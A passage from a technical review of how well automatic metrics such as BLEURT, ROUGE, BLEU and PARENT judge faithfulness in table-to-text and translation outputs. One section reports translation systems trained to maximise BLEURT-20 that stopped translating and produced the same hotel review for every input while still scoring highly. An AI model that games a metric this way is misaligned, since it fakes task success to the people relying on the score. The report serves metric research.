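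*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) still uses BLEURT to measure how well a system reconstructs a sentence whose wording may vary, which is the kind of task BLEURT suits. The paper uses ChatGPT to check whether a generated conclusion contradicts its premises.

### Tests with inserted errors

Researchers test which errors affect a score by inserting one known error into a good output and measuring how far the score drops.

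Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) built *DEMETR*, a collection of about 31,000 examples for testing translation scores. They translated sentences from ten languages into English with Google Translate, corrected the results by hand, and then made 35 kinds of change, most of them in about 1,000 sentences of 15 to 25 words. One kind replaced a name, such as changing the talk-show host Stephen Colbert to John Oliver. Another replaced a number with a plausible alternative, such as another number from 1 to 12 for a month. They also classed each error by severity. Of the 14 scores they tested, the learned ones did far better than those that compare strings.

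*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reprints the DEMETR figures for BLEURT-20. The figures are ratios, where a higher value means a larger drop in the score. For scale, the value for an entirely unrelated translation is 0.81.

| Inserted change | Severity according to DEMETR | Sensitivity of BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated translation | baseline | 0.81 |
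| All words shuffled | baseline | 0.46 |
| Name replaced by another | critical | 0.20 |
| Last word repeated four times | minor | 0.17 |
| Name removed | critical | 0.15 |
| Statement negated | critical | 0.15 |
| Wrong gender of pronoun | critical | 0.10 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | critical | 0.09 |
| Whole sentence in lower case | minor | 0.08 |
| Misleading word added | critical | 0.07 |
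| Word misspelled | minor | 0.06 |
| Number replaced by another | critical | 0.05 |
| Spaces inserted around punctuation | minor | 0.05 |

BLEURT-20's score drops clearly for gross failures such as unrelated or scrambled text. Among small factual errors, a replaced name lowers the score most, which is better than the similar vectors for Lima and Quito would suggest. A false number lowers it less than writing the sentence without capitals does, and about as much as putting spaces around the punctuation. This is a problem for biographies, because so many of their facts are years. An added word that changes the meaning lowers the score only a little more than a false number does. In one DEMETR sentence, for example, "plants" that look their best in a natural environment become "power plants".

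Differences in wording also affect BLEURT scores, as they do ROUGE scores. If one biography scores 0.71 and another 0.74, the difference could come from a wrong year or from different phrasing.

Sai and colleagues compared the drop in the score with the drop that people thought appropriate. They wrote 34 templates for inserting errors, including some for data-to-text: a cricketer's birth year changes from 1990 to 1950, or the child prodigy Phillips becomes James. Fifteen annotators with a background in language processing rated how badly each kind of change damages a sentence, from 0 to 10. If *h* is the human score and *f* the automatic one, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the deviation is

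$$\big(h_{\text{altered}} - h_{\text{original}}\big) - \big(f_{\text{altered}} - f_{\text{original}}\big)$$

If people would deduct 0.8 for a wrong name and the automatic score falls by 0.2, the deviation is −0.6. In translation, BLEURT and BERTScore deviated substantially from human judgments for changed names, changed numbers, negations and opposites. Sai and colleagues report similar results across the other tasks. In data-to-text, most of the 25 scores they tested did not reflect added irrelevant text or a dropped name.

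This seems to clash with DEMETR on names, but the two studies measure different things. A drop of 0.2 can be BLEURT's largest response to a small factual error and still be far too small by human standards. Sai and colleagues also used the original BLEURT, because the software they used did not yet include BLEURT-20. Their measure is somewhat harsh on learned scores, which need not use the same scale as a human penalty. A drop of 0.2 would be plenty if paraphrases never moved BLEURT by more than 0.05, but they do move it. BLEURT was worse than BERTScore at keeping its score steady when "2 hours" became "two hours", but it detected jumbled word order where BERTScore did not.

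The results of He and colleagues look more favourable to BLEURT. They took 1,000 German sentences, each with two professional English translations, used one translation as the output and the other as the reference, and damaged the output in various ways. Their list of blind spots does not include BLEURT. However, a metric passed if its average score fell at all, and BLEU also passed all the translation tests. They did not try swapping names in the translation data because most of the texts had only one sentence.

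In one of their tests, they appended copies of the last four words to each translation. BLEURT passed because its average score fell from 0.716 for the undamaged translations to 0.666 with ten copies. Oddly, the score then rose to 0.683 with 20 copies and 0.689 with 30.

### Training against a known weakness

Researchers have tried hardest to fix errors with negation, which BERT itself handles poorly. In a 2020 study that Anschütz and colleagues describe, Allyson Ettinger gave BERT sentences with a missing category word, each in a positive version and a version with "not", and BERT filled in the category that fits the positive version both times. In an example from Anschütz and colleagues, BLEURT-20 gives a score of 0.67 to a sentence that says the opposite of the reference in slightly different words.

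To remedy this, they assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations with a target score of 0 and half paraphrases with a target of 1. They then trained a small version of BLEURT further on these pairs and some translation ratings, and called it NegBLEURT. Its sensitivity to negation on DEMETR is 0.93, compared with 0.15 for BLEURT-20. Sensitivity also rises from 0.20 to 0.38 for names and from 0.05 to 0.09 for numbers.

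But NegBLEURT's scores are more spread out in general, and an unrelated translation now has a sensitivity of 1.64. Dividing by that figure makes the two versions easier to compare:

| Inserted change | BLEURT-20, share of the drop for an unrelated translation | NegBLEURT, same share |
|---|---|---|
| Statement negated | 19% | 57% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 11% | 23% |
| Name replaced | 25% | 23% |
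| Number replaced | 6% | 5% |
| All words shuffled | 57% | 3% |

On this reading, the extra training fixed its target error, helped with a related one and did not help with names and numbers. The collapse for shuffled words may be due more to the small network, whose vectors have 128 numbers, than to the negation data. The comparison suggests that a learned score can learn to detect a kind of error if its training data contain enough clear examples. One could presumably make similar data for birth years, but the retrained score would still only check the years against the reference.

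All these tests use artificial errors, and Gehrmann and colleagues cite research from 2020 that found it difficult to move from artificial errors to real ones. Most of the tests also concern translation. Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues (2025) do use tables in *TabXEval*, but as the output, comparing a generated table with a correct one. They altered 50 tables in five ways each, with changes such as missing rows, swapped values and converted units, and had experts rank the results. BLEURT was among the existing scores they tried, the best of which had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the experts, so BLEURT's can't have been higher.

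### What happens when a system learns to please BLEURT

The tests so far used errors chosen without regard to BLEURT. A system trained to get a high BLEURT score may find weaknesses that those errors don't expose. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to score highly on BLEURT-20.

They started from ordinary systems and continued with minimum risk training. For each sentence, the system generates 12 candidate translations, a program scores them against the reference, and training makes high-scoring candidates more probable. Formally, it minimises the expected loss

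$$\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

where $P(\hat y)$ is the probability that the system gives to candidate $\hat y$, and the loss $\Delta$ is lower the better the candidate scores against the reference *y*.

For English to German, BLEURT rose by 15%, while BLEU fell by 100%, and BERTScore and COMET (another learned score, which also takes the source sentence as input) fell below zero. The system had stopped translating and tended to produce the same garbled German hotel review, about the good location and the obliging staff, whatever the English sentence was. BLEURT-20 gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

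Yan and colleagues traced the hotel theme in the system's output to the translation data, which contain many hotel reviews. It is less clear why BLEURT rates this text so highly, but they suspect that BLEURT's own training data have a similar bias.

Training on BLEURT also hurt the other scores when the system translated from English into Chinese or Finnish, but translation into English remained stable in all three language pairs. Since most table-to-text work is in English, the experiment is a warning about English biographies but doesn't show that they would go the same way. Training on COMET, which uses the source, caused no collapse, but the lack of a source doesn't explain BLEURT's collapse, because training on a version of UniTE, a third learned score, that compares only the output and the reference didn't cause one either.

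As a remedy, Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with other scores, or with the ordinary training objective, which rewards reproducing the reference word by word. Using BLEURT to choose the best of a few finished systems exploits its weaknesses much less than training on it does. Anyone who read a dozen of the German test translations would also have noticed this particular failure, because 1,075 of the 3,003 were the same hotel review, in two versions that differ by one capital letter.

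## When the reference itself says more than the source

The references for the invented painters contained only facts from their tables, but many real references, such as those in WikiBio, contain information that nobody could get from the table. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) calls such references divergent. Divergent references also tend to leave out facts that are in the table.

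When the reference contains facts that are not in the source, a system scores higher if it reproduces those facts or happens to guess them. It also scores lower if it states true facts that the reference omits.

### The drummer from Seattle

Dhingra and colleagues illustrate this with the WikiBio entry for Michael Dahlquist. The infobox gives a birth date and place (Seattle, Washington), a death date and place (Skokie, Illinois), "Drummer" as occupation and "Drums" as instrument. (It also has "Male" under genres.) It doesn't name a band, but the reference calls Dahlquist a drummer "in the Seattle band Silkworm". They made up three outputs, which all begin with the name and dates and differ only in how they end:

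| Ending of the output | Supported by the table? | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | no | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| was a drummer | yes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The paper's own score, PARENT, also uses the table. BLEU ranks the sentence with the wrong band, the Grateful Dead, first. ROUGE scores the shortest output slightly higher, but it still ranks the Grateful Dead sentence above the one with the correct birthplace. The false ending shares "in the" and "band" with the reference, while "from" and "Washington" in the correct sentence match nothing in it.

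A little algebra shows when a guess pays. ROUGE-1 is *F* = 2*m*/(*a* + *b*), with *m* matching words in texts of *a* and *b* words. Suppose a system considers adding one more word, which has probability *p* of matching the reference. The expected score becomes 2(*m* + *p*)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is higher than before exactly when

$$p > \frac{m}{a+b} = \frac{F}{2}$$

When the *F* score is 0.6, adding a word with more than a 30% chance of appearing in the reference raises the expected score, whether or not the table supports the word. Adding a word with less than a 30% chance lowers the expected score, even if the table supports it.

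The second effect is easy to find in real outputs. One system that Dhingra and colleagues trained described the Croatian footballer Vedran Nikšić as a forward "who is currently a free agent". The table supports this, but the reference doesn't mention it. Deleting those six words would raise the sentence's ROUGE-1 from 0.67 to 0.83.

Divergent references also cause harm before scoring, because developers train systems to reproduce them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, argue that a system trained on tables paired with such references usually learns to produce phrases with no basis in the table. If so, producing these phrases makes the system's output unfaithful but also helps its score.

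### How the scores compare with people's preferences

To measure the effect, Dhingra and colleagues collected outputs from 16 table-to-text models for 1,100 WikiBio tables. Crowd workers saw a table with two texts and chose the better summary. They were asked to consider naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness, and to mark a text down for any information that wasn't in the table, even if it was true. About 500 workers made 8,800 comparisons, one worker per pair, and Thurstone's statistical method turned the wins and losses into a score for each model.

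The workers also judged the references, which scored 0.20. The pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly from the table, scored 0.40, and the other models scored between −0.28 and −0.12. By these workers' standards, then, the text used as the ideal in ROUGE and BLEU was worse than some of the outputs scored against it.

In a separate task, three workers judged whether each reference mentioned only information that one could infer from its table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something extra. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was a modest 0.30 because workers sometimes disagreed about what counts as a reasonable inference. The exact percentage therefore depends on how strictly one reads the table, but even a much lower figure would leave a large problem. Rashkin and colleagues found the same problem outside WikiBio when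 they had people rate references for attributability. For a later set of fictional biographies, people edited the texts to fit the tables.

Dhingra and colleagues then calculated system-level correlations between the automatic scores and the workers' preferences for two groups of models. The first group contained a template, two simple neural networks and a pointer-generator. The second contained only the pointer-generator, run with 13 settings that differed in how it searched for the best sentence and how strongly it favoured long ones.

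| Score | Four kinds of model | 13 settings of one model |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 |
| CIDEr (an overlap score that gives rare words more weight) | 0.674 | −0.516 |
| METEOR | 0.697 | −0.079 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 |

The negative numbers mean that a developer who chose settings by ROUGE, as is common, would tend to pick the ones people liked less. The column with these numbers is also the more relevant one for faithfulness, because all 13 settings produced fluent text and differed mainly in how much information they gave and how accurate it was.

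These correlations are imprecise because they are computed over four and 13 points. When Dhingra and colleagues resampled the tables 500 times, ROUGE's correlation of −0.585 had a spread of about 0.15, which still leaves it well below zero. The workers also gave an overall preference, so the correlations don't isolate faithfulness.

Extra facts in the references are probably not the main cause of the trouble in the second column. Dhingra and colleagues repeated the calculation on samples with different proportions of divergent references. Across the 13 settings, BLEU did worst when every reference was faithful to its table. The faithful references omitted much of the table, so BLEU penalized models that reported more of it, while the workers did not. A developer who deletes the divergent references from a test set may therefore make BLEU less useful.

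### PARENT: adding the table to the comparison

PARENT stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table". It still counts n-grams, but it gives credit for correct facts that the reference omits and doesn't penalize the output for leaving out the reference's extra facts.

For both purposes, PARENT needs an estimate of whether the table supports an n-gram *g*. Dhingra and colleagues call this the entailment probability, *w*(*g*). In the simpler version, PARENT-W, it is the share of words in *g* that occur anywhere in the table, including the field names. For Dahlquist, "seattle" has a *w* of 1, "silkworm" has 0 and "from seattle" has 0.5. Another version, PARENT-C, estimates from training data how often a word appears in the text when a given word appears in the table.

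Let *c*(*g*) be the number of times *g* occurs in the output, *r*(*g*) the number in the reference, and *m*(*g*) the smaller of the two. The precision for n-grams of length *n* is

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_g \big( m(g) + [c(g) - m(g)]\,w(g) \big)}{\sum_g c(g)}$$

An n-gram that matches the reference earns full credit, and one that doesn't match earns *w*(*g*). The recall against the reference is

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_g m(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_g r(g)\,w(g)}$$

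An output loses nothing here by leaving out "silkworm", because the word's *w* is 0. PARENT takes the geometric mean of each quantity over lengths of one to four words, as BLEU does.

There is also a recall against the table. For each of its *K* values $v_k$, such as "Seattle, Washington", a program finds the share of the words that occur in the output in the same order, and then averages:

$$E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{LCS}(v_k, \text{output})}{|v_k|}$$

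LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. The two recalls combine into

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\,E_r(T)^{\lambda}$$

and PARENT is the F score of precision and this combined recall. If no human ratings are available for choosing λ, one sets 1 − λ to the reference's own recall against the table. A reference that covers most of the table then counts for more. In WikiBio λ averages 0.6, which means that by this measure a typical reference covers only about 40% of its table.

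The table again describes Ana Ruiz, a painter born in Lima in 1950, but the reference is now the divergent "ana ruiz is a painter who trained in paris". The output is faithful to the table: "ana ruiz is a painter born in lima in 1950". If we count only single words for now, six of the output's ten words match the reference. Of the other four, "lima" and "1950" are in the table and count 1 each, while "born" and the second "in" count 0, so precision is 8/10. Only "ana", "ruiz" and "painter" have any weight in the reference, and the output has all three, so recall against the reference is 1. The output also contains all four table values, so recall against the table is 1. F is 2 × 0.8 × 1/1.8, or 0.89.

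An output that matches the reference except for saying "rome" instead of "paris" has a precision of 8/9. It contains two of the four table values, so its recall against the table is 0.5. The reference covers the same two, so λ is 0.5, the combined recall is √0.5 = 0.71, and F is 0.79. The table below also includes an output that copies the reference exactly.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | PARENT-W, single words only | BLEU | PARENT-W, full version |
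|---|---|---|---|---|
| …born in lima in 1950 (faithful) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| …who trained in rome (unsupported, differs from reference) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| …who trained in paris (unsupported, matches reference) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

PARENT ranks the faithful output first when it counts single words, but last when it counts runs of up to four words, as the real score does. This happens because connecting words like "born in" appear in neither text and lower the score of every run that includes them. PARENT has this weakness on short sentences with little shared wording, but it ranked the Dahlquist outputs correctly. Even here, the Rome sentence leads by only 0.04 on PARENT, compared with 0.45 on BLEU.

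### How well PARENT works

Dhingra and colleagues compared PARENT with two other metrics that use the table. BLEU-T is BLEU with the table's values added as extra references. RG-F uses a neural network to turn the output back into a table and compares that with the original table. The correlations here are averages over the two groups of models. The last column shows how often each metric scored the worker's choice higher than the other text in the pair; random guessing would do so half the time.

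| Score | Average system-level correlation | Agreement on single pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.478 | 55.6% |
| BLEU-T | 0.638 | 56.7% |
| RG-F | 0.758 | 58.8% |
| PARENT-C | 0.766 | 60.6% |
| PARENT-W | 0.838 | 59.8% |

PARENT-W's correlation was 0.912 for the four kinds of model and 0.763 for the 13 settings, where ROUGE's was negative. Both uses of the table matter, since the average correlation dropped to 0.168 without the entailment probabilities and to 0.328 without recall against the table. RG-F did just as well as PARENT-W on the 13 settings, even though its network was poor at recovering tables (an F score of 35%), presumably because the network's mistakes average out over many outputs.

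For single pairs, however, all five scores are only slightly better than chance. Some of the disagreement must come from the workers, since only one judged each pair and many differences were subtle. Still, a score with 60% agreement is too unreliable to use for finding the biography with an invented fact.

In *Data-QuestEval*, Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021) independently tested PARENT against ratings of how well a text represents the meaning of its data. For the short knowledge graphs of WebNLG, PARENT's correlation with the ratings was 0.64 and BLEU's was 0.51. For WikiBio, with 200 examples and three recent models, the correlations were 0.095 and 0.081, and neither differed significantly from zero. PARENT's advantage on WikiBio thus seems to disappear when the models are good and texts are evaluated individually.

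Because PARENT-W matches words, it has trouble with paraphrase, as Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge. If a table gives France as the birthplace and the output calls the person French, PARENT-W counts "French" as unsupported. It also ignores which field a word came from. An output that swaps Dahlquist's birthplace and place of death, saying Dahlquist was born in Skokie and died in Seattle, gets the same score as the correct version if the reference mentions neither place.

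PARENT's most serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness is that it gives full credit for anything in the reference. In the example above, "paris" raises precision to 1.00 although nothing in the table supports it. Dhingra and colleagues chose this deliberately because they considered it unlikely that a system would produce the same extra words as the reference without having seen them. They give "Silkworm" as an example. That assumption was reasonable for small networks trained on infoboxes in 2019. But a current language model was probably trained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia article and may well add "Silkworm" even though it isn't in the table. PARENT would give full credit for this addition, which is true but unfaithful to the table.

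Wang and colleagues removed this credit in PARENT-T, which compares the output only with the table. On Wikiperson, a dataset of longer biographies, it ranked systems quite differently from BLEU. Of the five systems they compared, an earlier one designed for that dataset had the lowest BLEU (16.2) but the second-highest PARENT-T (54.2). When they gave their own system a way to copy words from the table, its BLEU barely changed, from 24.5 to 24.6, while its PARENT-T rose from 49.9 to 54.3. But copying is bound to raise a score that counts words from the table, so the rise is weak evidence that the output became more faithful.

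Comparing an output with a whole table can also reward irrelevant detail. *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset in which systems describe highlighted table cells, therefore uses a modified version of PARENT that gives the extra credit for recall only when the output mentions those cells.

### When people write the reference from the data

The references in WebNLG have a different origin. People wrote them from the data, one to five linked facts such as a person's birthplace, so they had little reason to add anything. Here BLEU does much better. Dhingra and colleagues calculated correlations with human ratings for nine systems from the WebNLG challenge:

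| Score | Grammar | Fluency | Agreement with the data's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.775 |
| PARENT-W | 0.821 | 0.768 | 0.887 |
| PARENT-C | 0.851 | 0.809 | 0.877 |

PARENT still does better on meaning, but BLEU's 0.775 is far better than any of its results on WikiBio. When a reference says little beyond what is in the data, resembling the reference is almost the same as being faithful. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026), which reports BLEU and ROUGE alongside an entailment check, gives a simple example. The table lists Don Fulgencio among the Argentine films of 1950, the reference calls it a 1950 Argentinian film, and the output calls it a 1950 Argentine film.

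But the datasets differ in more than the origin of their references. WebNLG inputs are shorter, many have two or three references, and the nine systems were of very different kinds, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A cleaner test would change only the references. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes a 2024 study that did this for news summaries by GPT-3. When the researchers replaced the datasets' own references with summaries by freelance writers, ROUGE-L agreed better with human ratings of faithfulness.

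Collecting more references has had less consistent effects. *References Matter* (2025) found that metric scores correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings of individual summaries on both datasets tested. BLEURT often did worse than ROUGE with one reference but better with several. For summaries by large language models, however, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered the correlations.

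### Counting overlap with the source

One could keep the counting but compare the output with the source instead of the reference. This would show how much of the failure comes from the reference rather than the counting.

Rebuffel and colleagues compared the reference and the source data fairly directly as a basis for scoring. Their score, QuestEval, generates questions from one text, has a model answer them from the other, and checks whether the answers agree. They ran it once with the reference and once with the data. It correlated slightly better with ratings of meaning when it used the data, at 0.735 versus 0.71 on WebNLG and 0.182 versus 0.152 on WikiBio. They suspect that some references describe their tables inaccurately.

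For plain overlap, the broadest evidence comes from *TRUE* (2022), which covers 11 datasets in which people had labelled texts as consistent or inconsistent with a source text. The study leaves out tables. It gave ROUGE and the other scores the source in place of a reference, and measured how well they separated the two groups. The measure is the AUROC, here multiplied by 100, so that guessing gets 50. ROUGE-L averaged 69.2, BLEU 66.5 and BLEURT-20 71.4, while an entailment model reached 81.5. The averages hide large differences:

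| Dataset | ROUGE-L with the source: consistent texts | Inconsistent texts | AUROC of ROUGE-L | AUROC of the entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (chatbot replies based on Wikipedia) | 0.465 | 0.159 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| PAWS (sentence pairs with nearly the same words) | 0.832 | 0.734 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| QAGS-XSum (short news summaries) | 0.051 | 0.050 | 52.9 | 83.8 |
| MNBM (short news summaries, from Maynez and colleagues) | 0.044 | 0.047 | 47.5 | 77.9 |

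In BEGIN, inconsistent replies share few words with the source, so counting shared words works and even beats the entailment model. This count is useless for the news summaries, partly because of the F-score formula. An 18-word summary of a 340-word article can share at most 18 words with it, so its F score cannot exceed 0.10 and depends heavily on length.

PAWS shows a different limitation. In one of its sentences, Tommy Lee produces some tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays on them, and the altered version swaps the two. Both versions contain the same names, so a score that counts single words gets an AUROC of 51.1, barely better than guessing. ROUGE-L gets 82.2 because it accounts for word order.

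Overlap with the source is also less useful for detecting small errors. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined answers to questions about financial documents and measured the share of each answer's n-grams that also occur in the document. In the original collection, the false answers were loose fabrications, and the median share was 0.338 for false answers and 0.545 for faithful ones. When the false answers were instead correct answers with a targeted edit, the averages were 0.271 and 0.321, a gap less than a quarter as large.

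A more favourable result comes from hotel advertising. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, examined short "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. They had no references, so they compared each highlight with its description. For 120 highlights, they correlated the scores with the percentage of annotators who saw an error, using 19 to 22 annotators per highlight after excluding those who failed an attention check. These are rank correlations, with the sign reversed so that higher is better:

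| Score, computed against the description | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Overlap of single words | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU without the length penalty | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L, F | 0.41 |
| Similarity of whole-text vectors (LaBSE) | 0.12 |

Counting shared words came close to the best entailment model and beat most of the trained methods, including two older entailment models with correlations below 0.1. These correlations are for single texts, where overlap with a reference usually does badly. This suggests that counting words has some value, and that much of its poor record comes from comparing with the wrong text. The study can't settle this, because the highlights had no references, so nobody could compare the same count against the source and against a reference.

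The result also didn't carry over well to a second set of 496 highlights generated by a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The correlation with the presence of any marked error was only 0.17 for word overlap and 0.22 for the entailment model. Poor labels may explain this. Only a third of the annotators passed both attention checks, and when in-house experts reviewed a sample, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. Each highlight also had just two annotators, so the labels are much coarser than the percentages in the first set.

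But overlap was an especially weak signal of outright contradictions of the description, at 0.05, and the overlap of names alone was nearly unrelated to errors in both sets. This is consistent with the financial answers and the arithmetic in the Lima and Quito example. When the output is compared with the source, a system no longer scores higher by guessing what a Wikipedia editor knew, but it still loses only one matching word for naming the wrong city.

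## Descriptions of health-survey tables: scores against human ratings

Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues (2022), in *TATA*, collected sources, references and human ratings for the same outputs, all of which are needed to test whether a score works better with the source or with references. They took charts from 71 reports by the Demographic and Health Surveys Program, which publishes national statistics on fertility, nutrition and child health. Annotators copied the charts into tables, along with the reports' descriptions of them, and professional translators supplied the missing languages. The dataset, TaTA, covers Arabic, English, French, Hausa, Igbo, Portuguese, Swahili and Yorùbá, with Russian as an extra test language.

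One of the tables, in slightly simplified form, gives the percentages of women and men aged 15 to 49 who own a home or land, whether alone or jointly:

| | Own a home | Own land |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 18 | 15 |
| Men | 40 | 34 |

One of its references says that men are more than twice as likely as women to own a home.

### What the raters decided

Gehrmann and colleagues trained three versions of mT5, Google's multilingual language model, to describe the tables. One had 13 billion parameters and the other two had 300 million. For each table in the development and test sets, a rater fluent in the language judged one reference and one sentence from each model.

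In a variant of the protocol by Rashkin and colleagues, the rater decided whether the sentence was understandable and, if so, whether all of it was attributable to the table, its title and its unit of measure. A single wrong number made the sentence fail, although "two thirds" for 65% was acceptable. In the instructions' example, a sentence naming the provinces with the highest and lowest fertility passes, but one that links the differences to education and family planning fails because the table gives no reasons for them.

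These are averages over the eight main languages:

| Text | Understandable | Understandable and attributable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85% | 53% |
| Large model | 74% | 44% |
| Small model with extra training on African languages | 26% | 4% |
| Small model | 18% | 3% |

Even the best model failed more than half the time, and the references did only slightly better. References mostly failed attribution because they contained unclear expressions or information that wasn't in the chart. But every test table has at least three references and the raters saw only one, so most tables probably have at least one good reference.

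### How the scores compare

Gehrmann and colleagues then correlated each score with the label "understandable and attributable" across individual sentences. For scores that use references, they took the best match. They also tried a simple comparison of each sentence with its source table, using the F score for shared words.

| Score | Compared with | Correlation | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
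| chrF | references | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L, F | references | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| BLEURT-20 | references | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Word overlap, F | table | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The last column is a conversion, because a correlation with a yes-or-no label is hard to picture. Suppose that a score is normally distributed among the sentences that pass and among those that fail, with the same spread, and that the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If a share *p* of the sentences pass, then

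$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over the four kinds of text, *p* is about 0.26. Given a passing and a failing sentence, then, BLEURT-20 would score the passing one higher about 58% of the time.

PARENT, which uses both the table and the references, gave only one score for the whole test set, so this correlation could not be calculated for it. At system level, it was similarly poor.

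About two thirds of the sentences that failed did so because the raters couldn't understand them, so the combined label is only partly a test of faithfulness. BLEURT-20 had a correlation of 0.22 with understandability alone, the highest of the existing scores. Understandability has a correlation of about 0.59 with the combined label, by the percentages above. If BLEURT-20 could not distinguish attributable sentences from unattributable ones at all, its correlation with the combined label would be 0.22 × 0.59, or about 0.13. The measured value is 0.12, so there is no sign that BLEURT-20 detected anything about attribution in this test.

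chrF does a little better by the same reasoning. Its correlation with understandability was at most 0.13, which would account for 0.08 of its 0.16.

The correlations seem to pool all the languages, which may partly explain why they are weak. If a metric tends to give higher scores in French than in Yorùbá, that difference adds noise unrelated to quality.

### Sentences that combine several cells

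The poor result for word overlap with the table is the more surprising one, since no reference is involved. The likely reason is what the sentences say. Raters judged that over 75% of the attributable ones required comparing or reasoning over several cells, and a typical sentence drew on about eight. (The 75% is rough, because raters seem to have understood the question differently. The Yorùbá raters said yes for practically every sentence and the French raters for about 30%.)

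According to the home-ownership table, "men are more likely than women to own land" is true and "women are more likely than men to own land" is false. Both sentences use the same words, so a count of shared words gives them the same score, as with the swapped names in PAWS.

When a sentence gives a number calculated from the table, a false version can score higher than the correct one. Home ownership is 40% for men and 18% for women, so "the gap between men and women who own a home is 22 points" is correct. The sentence has 13 different words, and five of them (*men*, *women*, *own*, *a* and *home*) are among the table's 10 different words, so F is 10/23, or 0.43. Changing "22" to "18" makes the sentence false but raises F to 12/23, or 0.52, because "18" is in the table.

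Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2022), in *Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models*, marked errors in four models' descriptions of political tables. All four models described Sanetomi Sanjō, who died at 53, as Japan's "longest-lived" prime minister, when he was the shortest-lived. The models had only Sanjō's own row as input, so they could not have made the comparison and should have left it out. Another output had a Bulgarian party winning "58,860 of the 164 seats", giving its number of votes as its number of seats. In all four models, the most common errors were wrong words, mostly verbs and prepositions, such as "defeated" for "lost to", rather than wrong names or numbers.

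*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) separates the requirement to use only what is in the table from the requirement to get the relations right. Four language models wrote statements about invented 15-row tables, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Checking "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" means selecting the people over 70, counting those who are self-employed or retired, and seeing whether they make up more than half. The first column below covers all the statements the study could process, and the second covers the statements that people checked, which describe 30 tables per model.

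| Model | Statements that use only table content | Statements that people judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.5% | 96.5% |

The smallest model never added content from outside the table, but it was still wrong almost half the time. Checking that every name and value occurs in the table would have missed all of those errors. The strongest model made few errors of any kind, but 15 rows is not many, and larger tables may well be harder.

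### StATA: training a score on the ratings

Since no existing score worked, Gehrmann and colleagues trained their own, called StATA. They took the 13-billion-parameter mT5 and trained it on the ratings from the development set, with a target of 1 for sentences that had passed both questions and 0 for all others. They made three versions that differ only in what the network receives along with the output:

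| Input besides the output | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Table | 0.66 |
| Table and references | 0.61 |
| References | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.66 corresponds here to an AUROC of 0.91. All three versions use the same network and training ratings, so they allow a fair comparison of source and reference. The version given the table correlated better with human ratings than the version given references, and adding references to the table lowered the correlation. Network size also matters, since a version built on a much smaller mT5 reached a correlation of only 0.21 with the table as input.

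However, some of StATA's success may come from detecting which sentences the small models wrote. Those models wrote half of the rated sentences, and nearly all of theirs failed. A score based only on whether a small model wrote the sentence would have a correlation of about 0.5 with the label. StATA was trained on outputs of the same models, so it could have picked up their typical broken phrasing. The version with references alone, at 0.53, may do little more than that. The version with the table does better, but the study doesn't give a correlation within the large model's outputs, which would be more informative.

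Only one person rated each sentence, so agreement between raters cannot be measured. Gehrmann and colleagues instead compared the ratings with their own and found an F score of about 0.9. Raters' standards apparently varied by language. Of the large model's understandable sentences, raters accepted 91% in Igbo and 42% in Hausa, although the tables were translations of each other. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore advise against comparing languages.

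The choice of score changed one of the study's main conclusions. Gehrmann and colleagues trained a model on one language at a time and tested it on the others to see which language transfers best. Swahili was the best training language in almost every combination when scored with StATA, but Hausa and Yorùbá looked best on an average of the older scores.

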